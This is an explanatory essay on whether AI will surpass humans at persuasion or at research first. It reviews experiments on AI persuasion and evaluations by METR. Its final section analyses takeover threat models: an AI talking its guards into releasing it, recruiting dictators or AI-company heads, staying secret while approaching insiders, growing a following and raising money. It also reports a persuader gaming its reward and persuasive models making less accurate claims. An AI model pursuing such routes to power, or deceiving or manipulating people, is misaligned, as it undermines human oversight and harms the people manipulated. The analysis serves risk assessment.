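Research judgement is the hardest level to test, because a good choice of project may take years to show results. METR used a shorter task that needs some of the same judgement, asking models to design new evaluations of AI, which requires deciding what is worth measuring and how. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, where no computer can supply the right answer.

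The same article reports clear improvement. A year earlier, METR had rated models' evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", and it now rates Claude Opus 5.5's "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none was useful, unless an evaluation can meet METR's bar and still not be worth running. It would also help to know how many human researchers' ideas the same staff would reject, since most research ideas are not very good.

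Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the article, was not surprised that models do badly on open-ended tasks. Ten days earlier, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan had described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's finding that models are also getting better at hard-to-score tasks does not contradict them, because the gap can still widen if models improve faster on checkable tasks.

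At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This is weaker evidence about AI's ability than the tests are. A mistake about direction can waste months of work and a lot of computing power, so a company might keep these decisions for its staff even if AI could make them well. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In one extrapolation from Anthropic's data, quoted by Mowshowitz, Claude is leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.

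Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. AI could therefore become better than leading scientists at choosing projects some time before anyone could show it. By contrast, a successful proof in Lean can be confirmed in a day.

### The levels AI has passed

AI has passed the human level at solving set problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where by November 2026 it had settled questions that had defeated the best experts for decades. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, it usually equals or beats skilled professionals, a lower standard than the best humans. The experiments in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters and professional canvassers had finished by May 2026, about six months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But AI may have had each skill before anyone tested it, and Recursive's system had set its records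 in AI engineering by June, so these dates don't establish which narrow skill came first.

AI can complete some whole research projects, but it fails too often on AI companies' own work to be left unsupervised. Epoch's staff still do their jobs better than the leading models would. AI also hasn't matched good researchers at deciding what to work on, and its best results on this in METR's tests are borderline.

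## How training improves each skill and where gains may level off

By late 2026, AI had beaten human experts at a narrow kind of persuasion and a narrow kind of research. Which skill reaches a broadly superhuman level first depends largely on how well developers can train each one. Training needs a score for each attempt, and a proof is much easier to score than a change of mind. However, ordinary training has already made AI more persuasive, apparently without anyone aiming for that.

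### What makes an AI persuasive

The largest study of this question appeared in Science in December 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models ranged from very small open models, which anyone can download and modify, to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced when the experiments ended in May 2025. The researchers varied the model, its post-training, its instructions and what it knew about the person it was talking to, and estimated how much each added to the persuasive effect.

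| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's main training | 1.6 pp |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 pp |
| A reward model choosing the replies of open models | 2.3 pp |
| A reward model choosing the replies of commercial models | 0.6 pp |
| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | 0.3 pp (could be chance) |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 pp |
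| Information about the persuadee | 0.4 pp |

The GPT-4o comparison is between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of the model, which are thought to be the same size. The gap between them is larger than the 3.2 percentage points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. This shows that post-training can matter a great deal, but OpenAI has not published what it changed, so we can't tell which part of post-training made the difference.

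Size had a clear effect among open models that the researchers post-trained in the same way. Among the companies' own models, the estimated effect of ten times the computation was only 0.3 percentage points (confidence interval −1.2 to 1.9). Each company post-trains its models differently, which could hide an effect of size.

The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Two strategies popular in political psychology, arguing from the persuadee's own moral values and spending the first part of the conversation drawing out their views, did worse than that basic instruction.

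Personalization added little, even when the model had the person's opinion, their reasons for it, and their age, gender and party. In 2023 Altman worried about AI tools that tailor messages to each voter, and these results suggest the tailoring is the less important part. But people reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, so the experiments measured only the benefit of having such information beforehand.

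### How the reward model chose replies

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o. At each turn it chose the most promising of 12 candidate replies in one experiment and of 20 in another. How much this helps depends on how different the candidates are. If their true effects follow a bell curve, the average gain from choosing is roughly:

gain = c × r × s

Here, s is the standard deviation of the candidates' effects, r is the correlation between the reward model's predictions and those effects, and c depends on the number of candidates. For 12 candidates c is 1.63, and for 20 it is 1.87, so eight more candidates raise the gain by only about 15%. If the candidates are nearly identical, s is close to zero and choosing among them hardly helps. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as a reason the gain was small for commercial models, since post-training may make their replies more alike.

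All candidates at a given turn also followed the same persuasion strategy. The researchers expect that a reward model would do better if it could choose between strategies, so their estimates are probably too low.

With the reward model, a small open model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 to 9 percentage points, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This suggests that people with little computing power could build a highly persuasive model, although this one still relied on a version of GPT-4o to choose its replies.

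### The loss of accuracy

The changes that made AI more persuasive usually made it less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor. Among open models, the reward model reduced accuracy by about two percentage points.

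False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. In one condition, when the researchers told a large open model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Anthropic's 2024 test suggested otherwise, because Claude was most persuasive when it was free to invent evidence, but readers in that test saw only one short argument and could not reply.

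AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material. The 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive fit that explanation. Their average effect was 15.9 percentage points. The AI made about 22 checkable claims in each, four times the usual number, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% normally.

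A developer could in principle train an AI to be both persuasive and accurate by having an automated fact-checker lower its score for false claims. That would probably make the AI somewhat less persuasive, because it would have fewer claims to use.

### Differences between companies' models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The models argued about the minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. The researchers measured the change in the share of people who held the position the AI argued for, so their percentages are not comparable with average shifts on a 100-point scale.

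In Chen and Kalla's earlier experiments, chatbots did no better than campaign advertisements, but this time they were more persuasive. On tuition, they raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video. The evidence on the minimum wage is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, and the researchers had to use an estimate from their earlier study.

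In the second experiment, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). The order was the same on both issues. Chance could explain the gaps between neighbouring models in this ranking, but it is unlikely to explain Claude's lead over Grok on the minimum wage (6 points, with a margin of error of about 4).

Instructions to use information raised Claude's persuasive effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and Grok's from 10.4 to 13.7, but reduced GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. With simple instructions, GPT-5 often urged people to take some action, such as calling their representative, and conversations with more of this advice had larger effects. The advice may not have caused the larger effects, since GPT-5 may have offered it mainly to people who were already changing their minds. If information instructions also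 make newer GPT models less persuasive, the experiments against human experts understated how persuasive they can be, because the models were told to provide information in those experiments.

### Grading a proof and grading a persuader

A proof checker grades each attempt without a person and always gives the same proof the same grade. A model can also attempt the same theorem thousands of times, starting from the same point each time.

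A persuadee's final rating is a much poorer score, because nobody knows what that person would have said without the conversation. Researchers therefore have to compare groups. To tell which of two AI persuaders is better, they need about this many conversations with each:

n per group = 15.7σ² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the final ratings and δ is the difference the researchers want to detect. 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which reflects the common standards of a 5% risk of finding a difference that does not exist and an 80% chance of finding one that does. Suppose σ is 20 points.

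| Difference to detect | Conversations per group |
|---|---|
| 10 pp | 63 |
| 5 pp | 250 |
| 2 pp | 1,600 |
| 1 pp | 6,300 |
| 0.5 pp | 25,000 |

Detecting half as large a difference in persuasiveness takes four times as many conversations. As training improves and the remaining gains get smaller, each gain takes more conversations to confirm.

The cost is still modest for a large company. At 14 minutes per conversation and £12 an hour, as in the experiments against experts, each conversation costs £2.80 in pay. Detecting a 1 pp difference would cost about £35,000, and testing 100 such changes would cost £3.5 million. Finding enough new people to persuade may be harder than paying them, because those 100 tests would take about 1.26 million conversations, or about 11 for each of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active American users.

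The formula also applies to confirming an improvement, which takes more evidence than training does. Reinforcement learning can use noisy scores because the errors average out over many attempts. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 400 conversations is typically within about one point of the true average.

Persuasion is also difficult to train because hearing one argument can affect how a person responds to the next. Some common training methods have a model try the same task several times and reward the attempts that did better than the others. This works well for proving a theorem, but a person who has just changed their mind can't go back to their old opinion for the next attempt.

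### Simulated persuadees

An AI that plays the person being persuaded can restart the conversation as often as necessary. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to persuade by having it practise on a larger one. The larger model played people with different reasons for resisting, such as a firm belief or a dislike of pressure, and the small model had to work out the reason for itself.

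The simulated persuadee also allowed the researchers to score every message. After each exchange they made a temporary copy of the conversation and asked the persuadee three yes-or-no questions, including whether it felt more open to the proposal. They calculated the model's probability of answering yes minus its probability of answering no, averaged this over the questions, and called the result B. The reward for a message was half the change in B:

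reward = (B after − B before) ÷ 2

If B rises from −0.4 to 0.2, the message scores 0.3. Stopping a human conversation after every message to ask such questions would change the conversation.

The persuader also received a reward for the final outcome. After 3,840 practice conversations, it got full agreement in 52.5% of new scenarios. Training on the outcome alone produced full agreement in at most 35.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a much more capable model without this training, got it in 25.8%. The trained model usually opened by asking about the persuadee's concerns, and later moved on to concrete plans and asked for a decision.

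Doubling the weight of the message-by-message reward reduced agreement to 30%, because the persuader learned to raise that reward instead of securing agreement. The persuadee ended up about as positive as before, but the persuader was worse at turning that attitude into a decision.

The trained model also persuaded two AI models it had never practised on, getting agreement in 75% of conversations with one and 45% with the other. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found similar transfer between AI persuadees, though its small trained models remained less persuasive than the leading ones. Neither result shows that the skill works on people, since language models learn from much of the same text and may share the same weaknesses.

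Direct comparisons suggest that AI models are poor substitutes for people as targets of persuasion. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in the UK rate their views before and after reading Reddit comments. Six AI models then simulated each person from a description of their personality and background. When the models were given a person's starting view, five of the six had no overall bias towards agreement or disagreement. But they changed their views more often than people did, and by smaller amounts. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) also compares models with people who judged the same arguments, and examines where they differ.

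Pohl and colleagues found that the models could not predict which comments people would find convincing. Of the problems they found, this is the most serious for training, because training by reward depends on ranking better attempts above worse ones. The models' judgments of which comments were good also varied too little compared with people's, so training a persuader against these models would do little to teach it that different people need different arguments.

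### Learning from ordinary use

Companies with many users can get scores from people without paying them. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with advertisements. Advertisers had often tested several texts with the same picture and audience, so Meta could compare pairs of texts to see which got more clicks. It trained a reward model on these pairs, then used reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the advertisements, a step the Science study did not take.

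Meta tested the new model with nearly 35,000 advertisers over ten weeks in 2024. Advertisers given it got 6.7% more clicks per view than those whose model had only learned to imitate good examples. This increase is relative, so a click rate of 2% would rise to about 2.13%. The test is the clearest evidence that training on human behaviour can make AI more persuasive in everyday use, although a click is a very small commitment.

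The researchers would have preferred to train on purchases, but these were too rare and noisy. If 2% of people who click go on to buy something, a company has 50 times as many clicks as purchases to train on. Votes and lasting changes of opinion are even harder to train on, because a company usually cannot observe them.

Chatbot companies have plenty of people to learn from. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and comparing two persuaders to within 1 percentage point would take about one in 95,000 of them. The company could supply the missing control group by randomly giving users different versions of the model, but it would still need to know whose minds had changed. Some users write that an argument has convinced them, but most who change their minds probably say nothing.

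User ratings are a poor substitute for measuring persuasion. A user may rate a reply highly because it agrees with them, which rewards flattery instead of changing their mind. In the experiment with secretly biased advisers, people rated the harmful advisers almost as helpful as the neutral one, so training on ratings would not reliably discourage manipulation either.

### The case for persuasion first

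Language models learn from an enormous amount of human text, including speeches, advertisements and arguments. This gives them broad knowledge of what people believe and how they defend it. But the text rarely records whether an argument worked or what would have happened if the writer had tried another one. Similarly, reading thousands of sales pitches helps someone prepare to sell, but they also learn things from practicing with customers that they couldn't learn from the pitches.

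Developers also train models to give answers that people prefer. This could make AI more persuasive as a side effect, because people tend to prefer clear, confident and well-supported answers. The improvement in GPT-4o is consistent with this, although OpenAI's exact changes are unknown. Models are unlikely to learn to choose good research projects as a similar side effect, because a person reading a proposal cannot tell whether the project will succeed.

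Persuasion can also be quick. The conversations in which AI beat debaters lasted about 14 minutes, while a research project can take months and fail because of one early mistake. But this advantage applies only to short conversations, since building a political movement or winning someone's trust takes as long as a research project, and the feedback is just as slow.

Finally, the best humans were fairly easy to beat at text persuasion. Elite debaters moved opinions by only 3.6 percentage points more than ordinary people did, and Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that persuaders within the same group typically differed in skill by only about 0.7 percentage points. An AI that is somewhat better than the average person at this task is therefore already close to the best humans. In mathematics, the gap between an average person and a leading researcher is vast. This seems to me the strongest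 argument that AI would surpass humans at persuasion first, but it covers only the kind of conversation the researchers tested.

### The case for research first

The main advantage research has over persuasion in training is that its results are easier to grade. A model can attempt millions of mathematics and programming problems without anyone's help, and the scores are nearly free of noise. This explains much of AI's progress on set problems. The advantage applies less to carrying out whole projects or choosing what to work on, where results are slow and uncertain, as they are in persuasion.

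AI companies also have more reason to invest in training programming skill than persuasion, because they can sell programming skill and use it to build their next models. A company that trained its chatbot to change users' opinions would risk losing their trust. The experiments that used reinforcement learning to make models more persuasive trained only small models, so they do not show what a leading developer could achieve with its full resources.

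Advertising provides a strong commercial reason to make AI more persuasive. Jiang and colleagues cite a forecast of $513 billion for worldwide spending on online advertising in 2025. Investment in AI for advertising would mostly improve its ability to sell products, and it is unclear how well that ability would carry over to politics or negotiation.

Another argument for AI surpassing humans at research first is evolutionary. People have depended on persuading each other for as long as they have lived in groups, and those who did it well gained allies and mates. Advanced mathematics is far too recent for evolution to have improved people's ability to do it. Humans should therefore be close to the best possible at persuasion but far from it at mathematics, so a machine could surpass them more easily at mathematics.

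This argument is weaker than it looks for text conversations. Human persuasion evolved face to face, among people who knew each other and could see each other's expressions. AI has out-persuaded humans in typed exchanges with strangers about government policy, which evolution did not prepare anyone for. The argument is more convincing for charisma, friendship and leadership, which nobody has tested in a comparable way.

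Evolution probably also gave people defences against persuasion, since those who believed everything would have been easy to exploit. Because these defences make persuasion harder for humans and AI alike, they are a reason to expect small effects from any persuader but don't imply that AI will stay behind humans.

### Whether persuasion has a low ceiling

People can ignore an argument, dislike its conclusion or forget it by the next day, and perhaps no amount of skill can overcome this. If so, persuasion has a low ceiling. AI could quickly pass the best human persuaders and then stop improving at persuasion, while its research ability continued to rise.

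Early evidence suggested that gains in persuasiveness level off as models get larger. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages from 24 models on 25,982 people. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Larger models seemed to be more persuasive because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic, and a model that already does both has nothing more to gain from these skills.

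The limit on persuasion was higher in conversation. In the Science study, persuasion kept improving with model size, but each gain of 1.6 percentage points required ten times as much computation. At that rate, another 10 points would take about two million times as much. Size alone will therefore not make models dramatically more persuasive any time soon, and most further progress would have to come from post-training or new methods.

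Making more claims also has diminishing returns. In the 2026 experiments, the slowed AI made 12 claims instead of 37 and lost 4.2 percentage points. If the drop in claims fully explains that loss, each doubling of claims adds about 2.6 points. Doubling from 37 would mean 74 claims in 14 minutes, or one every 11 seconds, and many people would stop reading.

AI persuasion also seems to be improving slowly over time. In the Science study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 pp, averaged over all eight strategies. In the experiments against experts, six mostly newer models averaged 12.9 pp using only the strategy that had worked best. The issues and participants differed, which could hide a real improvement, but a large one is unlikely. By comparison, METR's time horizon for AI grew from about an hour to as much as 27 hours between March 2025 and November 2026.

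AI may still have room to become more persuasive. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, so about half still did not support it. Personalization has also had only a weak test. Some people respond to evidence and others to stories, so an AI that could tell which suits each person might do much better than one that gives everybody facts. The small benefit of background information suggests either that current models can't do this or that there is little to gain from it.

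The experiments also did not test whether there is a limit to how persuasive an AI can be over months, or when it can choose whom to talk to and when. A salesperson's results depend heavily on finding the right customers, and an AI could keep improving at that long after it had stopped getting better at individual conversations.

A low ceiling on persuasion would make it easier for AI to become superhuman at it first, because the best humans would also be close to the limit. It would also make the achievement less important, since outperforming debaters by five points would matter far less than research ability that keeps growing.

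### Whether progress on checkable tasks spreads

If training on mathematics and programming also improved other skills, developers would not need good ways to score persuasion or research judgement. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how far the gains from training spread, using copies of the same small model trained on 5,000 prompts each. One copy trained on mathematics problems scored by an automatic checker, and another trained on open-ended conversation scored by a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer.

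| Training | Standard maths | Hard competition maths | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths with a checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The mathematics scores are percentages of correct answers, and the conversation scores are based on how often an AI judge preferred the model's reply to another model's. Training on mathematics improved the score on one conversation test by 45% as much as training on conversation did, and on the other by 71% as much. A model trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, from a wider range of subjects, did no better in conversation, so more training of this kind would probably not close the gap.

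Training on conversation transferred more to other skills. It produced 93% of the gain on standard mathematics but only 61% on the hardest problems, so automatic checking may matter most at the frontier of research, where problems are hardest.

The models were small, and being good at conversation is not the same as being persuasive. An AI judge may also prefer answers that would not change anyone's mind. The experiment is evidence that gains from training on checkable tasks partly carry over to conversation, but it doesn't show whether the effect would be larger in the leading models.

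Differences between companies' models suggest that exam scores are a poor predictor of persuasiveness. Chen, Kalla and Le note that Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, about twice the score of OpenAI's o3 a few months earlier. Yet Grok was the least persuasive of the four models in November. They still conclude that gains in general ability have made AI substantially more persuasive. Their main evidence is that newer chatbots beat advertisements when an older one had not, but the newer chatbots also had different instructions and wrote more.

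Tadepalli thinks persuasion offers a rare test of whether progress spreads to tasks that are hard to evaluate, because election results can be compared with persuasion experiments. He takes AI's lack of visible influence on elections as a bad sign for other such tasks, including AI research. But few voters talk to campaign chatbots, so the elections mostly tested whether AI could get voters' attention. Success in the experiments may not show that progress spreads either, because developers also train their models directly on human preferences.

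Research judgement also seems to have improved, since METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations rose over the past year. If skills transfer only partly, both broad persuasion and choosing research projects will need slow, expensive real-world feedback. AI companies have more reason to pay for that feedback in research than in persuasion. Their staff already run experiments and record which ideas worked, and a model that learned from those records could help build the next model.

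## How persuasion could be turned into power

Persuasion gives an AI, or the people running it, power only when the persuaded people act, for example by granting the AI access, joining a movement, handing over money or voting a certain way. Writers on the subject disagree about how persuasive an AI would have to be to gain serious power this way, and about what else it would need.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

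In *Cognitive superpowers*, a chapter of the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how an AI might take over the world. He lists six skills that would matter most: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, inventing technology and doing economically valuable work. An AI skilled in social manipulation, which includes persuasion and an understanding of how people think, could recruit human supporters and draw on their resources, or persuade governments and organisations to follow a course of action. If its developers had confined it to an isolated computer, it could talk its guards into letting it out.

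According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, Bostrom counts a skill as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of the world. Beating champion debaters in 14-minute text conversations falls far short of that.

An AI with one extraordinary skill may need only ordinary persuasion to gain power. Bostrom retells a scenario by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an AI designs proteins that assemble into tiny machines and emails the DNA sequences to a laboratory. The AI then gets one person to mix the vials that arrive by post, by paying, blackmailing or fooling them. As Bostrom points out, people talk gullible strangers into following simple instructions every day.

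*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that until robots are as dexterous and as common as humans, a rogue AI would depend on people for physical work, including work in the industries that supply its energy and hardware. Persuasion should therefore matter most before robots can do that work.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the reading-group guide, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similar gain in power. Our ancestors' brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without giving them anything like human power over nature. The same doubt applies to persuasion, since being more persuasive helps only when there is somebody worth persuading.

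### Kokotajlo's persuasion tools

Bostrom thought that building a machine with any one of the superpowers was probably as hard as building one with general human-level intelligence. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, argued that AI could get much better at persuasion before it reaches that level, because persuasion does not require general intelligence. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Bostrom had in mind an AI that outdoes the rest of the world combined, while Kokotajlo meant tools that improve on what advertisers and campaigns already have.

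AI tools for persuasion include programs that analyse which messages work, feeds that select what people read, chatbots, and "coaches" that tell a human persuader what to say next. They don't need aims of their own, because the company, government or movement using them supplies the aim.

Kokotajlo thought the main effect would be on ideologies. Movements would use persuasion tools to win over outsiders and keep their own members loyal. Larger movements have more money and data, so they would have better tools, which would help them grow further. Kokotajlo expected this to leave the world with fewer, more powerful ideologies, each with fewer breakaway groups. People might even use the tools on themselves to strengthen their beliefs, which would make mistakes in their ideology very hard to correct. An AI would then have changed who holds power without anyone, including the AI, planning it.

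Kokotajlo thought progress would probably be gradual and that defences would improve too. He gave only a 5% chance that persuasion tools are a more important problem than AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend).

Parts of the argument have held up well. Chatbots now have enormous numbers of users, and Meta has trained an AI on people's reactions to advertisements. Kokotajlo expected AI to learn from millions of conversations which approach works on which kind of person. That part looks weaker, because information about the person being persuaded made little difference in the Science study. But the researchers had tens of thousands of conversations to learn from, so they did not test the idea at the scale Kokotajlo had in mind.

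The UK AI Security Institute's policy prevents Hackenburg and colleagues from sharing most of their transcripts, partly because records of how much each conversation changed a person's views could help train more persuasive models.

### The argument from dictators

The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a superintelligent AI could gain power through human proxies, since humans have already gained enough power to direct whole countries. Its examples are Hitler, Lenin, Bonaparte and Stalin, who even got the atomic bomb. The AI could help several ambitious people at once and put more effort into those who made progress. The post also cites cult leaders and religions, with less emphasis, as evidence that people can be gathered and made to work for a cause. It suggests that an AI would have an advantage over cult leaders because a god that answers prayers is easier to sell.

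These dictators may have been lucky, since most people with such ambitions fail. But Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. A strong and conscious desire for power is also much more common among dictators than among other people, which suggests that deliberate effort helped. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity, and an AI could also wait for a crisis.

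The examples show that one person can gain enormous power, but persuasion was only part of how Bonaparte and Stalin did it. Bonaparte was a general with troops behind him when he seized power, and Stalin rose largely by controlling appointments in the Communist Party. An AI would also have to keep control of its proxy. A dictator who no longer needed its advice could switch it off or start using a competitor's model. Supporting several proxies would make it more likely that one succeeds, but also more likely that one tells someone about the AI's support.

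### Winning over a few people with access or authority

An AI could gain power by persuading just one person who can change its permissions, sign a contract or give orders. The small average effects in experiments matter less here, because the AI needs to succeed only once.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* names the heads of AI companies as the obvious first targets. The author argues that they tend to expect AI to turn out well and, like everyone else, are biased towards things they helped create. An AI that controlled such a company could reach the company's users and hide spyware in the code its models write for other people. But the author gives no evidence that these executives are easier to persuade than anyone else. They also know about this risk, and their staff and boards might notice strange decisions.

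*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a rogue AI that persuades a dictator to help it in return for technological or political advantages. This is more a bargain than an argument, and it works only if the AI has something valuable to offer. The paper also notes that manipulation can be as subtle as nudging someone who is already choosing between two actions. Anthropic's trial with 50 analysts suggests such nudges can work on professionals, at least when both options are reasonable.

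An AI taking this route needs a way to contact the target, knowledge of what the person wants, and memory that lasts from one conversation to the next. It also needs secrecy. Suppose, for illustration, that each approach has a 5% chance of success and the AI approaches 20 people. If failed approaches have no consequences, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Now suppose each approach also has a 10% chance that the target reports it, which ends the attempt. The AI's chance of succeeding before anyone reports it is then at most 5 ÷ (5 + 10), or one in three, however many people it approaches.

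Either halving the risk of a report or doubling the success rate would raise that limit to one in two, so in this example being discreet helps as much as being persuasive.

### Building a following

A movement can supply labour, money, votes and protection only if its members stay and work together. The AI would need to remember them, give them useful things to do, settle their disputes and keep its message consistent across thousands of conversations, and some of this is management more than persuasion.

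*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* cites "AI psychosis", the delusions that some people develop while using chatbots, as proof that existing AI can gain followers. Such cases show that some people will upend their lives after talking to a chatbot. But because the chatbots mostly amplify users' own ideas, users end up with different beliefs, which is a poor basis for a movement.

A commenter on the post suggests a more modest version, in which a likeable AI brings together talented people who would not otherwise cooperate. Five people with different skills who trust each other through the same AI could achieve a lot. The commenter also has the impression that the most useful recruits, such as engineers and security experts, are unusually resistant to becoming attached to AI.

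Whether a following grows by itself depends on how many new converts each convert produces. The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose each convert brings 20 people into conversation with the AI, and 3% of them convert. Each convert then produces 0.6 more:

r = people brought into conversation × share who convert = 20 × 0.03 = 0.6

The first 1,000 converts produce 600, who produce 360, and so on. As long as r is below 1, the rounds shrink and the total approaches a limit:

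total = initial converts ÷ (1 − r) = 1,000 ÷ 0.4 = 2,500

| Share who convert | New converts per convert (r) | Total from 1,000 initial converts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | about 1,700 |
| 3% | 0.6 | 2,500 |
| 4% | 0.8 | 5,000 |
| 4.5% | 0.9 | 10,000 |
| 6% | 1.2 | grows until people run out |

At a 6% success rate, the total would pass a million in the 29th round if there were always new people to approach. The threshold is 5%, where each convert produces exactly one more. Kokotajlo argued that a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would be a big deal. In this example, the coach's value depends heavily on the starting rate. If the rate started at 3%, the coach would raise the total from 2,500 to about 4,500. If the rate started at 4.5%, the coach would raise it to 5.85%, above the threshold, and a movement that would have stalled would keep growing.

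### Whether the recruitment assumptions hold

An enthusiast could plausibly win one convert for every twenty conversations, since people are more likely to respond to a friend than to a campaign's text message. But converts often share friends, and many would invite the most receptive ones first, so later conversations would probably convert fewer people.

The conversion rate is harder to guess. In the experiments against human experts, the AI won over about half of a policy's initial opponents, but that figure doesn't fit the formula because a convert here is somebody who will spend weeks recruiting others, which is far harder than moving a slider on a survey. Converts must also stay convinced. If the AI converted 6% of people but only 15% of those stayed convinced long enough to recruit, r would fall from 1.2 to 0.18, and 1,000 initial converts would grow to only about 1,220.

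Religious history is another reason for caution. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* says that winning converts is very difficult because adults already hold competing beliefs, and that religions have grown mostly through high birth rates, conquest or adoption. We'd expect this if converts usually won over fewer than one new person each. The paper suggests that an AI could target children instead, but that would take many years to produce adult supporters and would probably alarm parents.

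Even above the threshold, a movement can run out of people long before everybody has joined. Suppose converts approach people at random, the AI converts 6% of those it talks to, and anyone who refuses once will always refuse. As converts increasingly approach people who have already refused or joined, r falls. The share of the population that ever talks to the AI, z, then satisfies the same equation as the final size of a simple epidemic:

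1 − z = e^(−1.2z)

The solution is about 31% of people. Since 6% of them convert, the movement ends up with about 2% of the population. In a country of 50 million adults, that is almost a million committed people, which is enough to matter a lot in politics but far from a majority. If people who refused were willing to listen again, the total could be much higher.

A company with a popular chatbot would not need growth of this kind. If it had 100 million users and won over one in 1,000, it would start with 100,000 converts. Even with r at 0.6, the total would grow to 250,000.

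### Raising money

Money can buy computing power, services and human help, so an AI that raised enough of it would need to persuade fewer people directly. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence.

At that rate, raising an extra £1 million would take about 4.7 million conversations. Participants had only £1 to give, and gifts outside the experiment can be larger. The canvassers' firm had raised an average of about £36.50 per donor for the same charity. It is unclear how much of the AI's advantage over the canvassers would remain for gifts of that size, or how many people would talk to it without being paid.

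The AI might also have to keep finding new donors. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's conversations nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on how much the participants donated.

An AI raising money for itself would need a bank account or a person willing to hold the money, and a story that passes checks by banks and donors. A charity or company already has both, so people using AI have a large advantage over an AI acting for itself. Scammers lack a legitimate reason to ask for money, but Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI would let them employ fewer people.

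The largest sums of money usually come from a few investors, lenders and governments. They examine a proposal for weeks and ask for evidence, so an AI seeking their money would need a convincing plan as well as skill at pitching it. It might do better to earn money through ordinary work, which Bostrom lists as a superpower separate from persuasion.

### Shaping public decisions

Persuading the public can change who governs and which laws they pass, but it takes far more conversations than persuading an official. The 2026 campaigns found that few voters talk to a chatbot that contacts them. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the number of people who see a piece of digital content tends to vary much more than how persuasive it is. A campaign to persuade the public may therefore gain more from reaching a larger audience than from making a better argument.

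An AI trying to influence a public decision needs access to platforms, knowledge of when the decision will be made and who can affect it, and a way to coordinate its messages. Such a campaign is harder to keep secret than an attempt to persuade a few people, because some of the thousands who receive the messages will publish them.

Amodei worries about persuasion over months or years. He expects that much more powerful models that knew people's daily lives and influenced them for that long could persuade many or perhaps most people to adopt any ideology. A leader could use such models to keep people loyal under repression that would otherwise make them rebel. He bases this partly on AI psychosis and "AI girlfriends", which show that AI can strongly influence some people. They are weak evidence about most people, and no experiment described so far has tried to change anyone's ideology over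 months.

Unlike a campaign, a government using AI to persuade people could require them to use its AI, block rival AIs and punish dissent, so it would not have to rely on persuasion alone.

### Who gains the power

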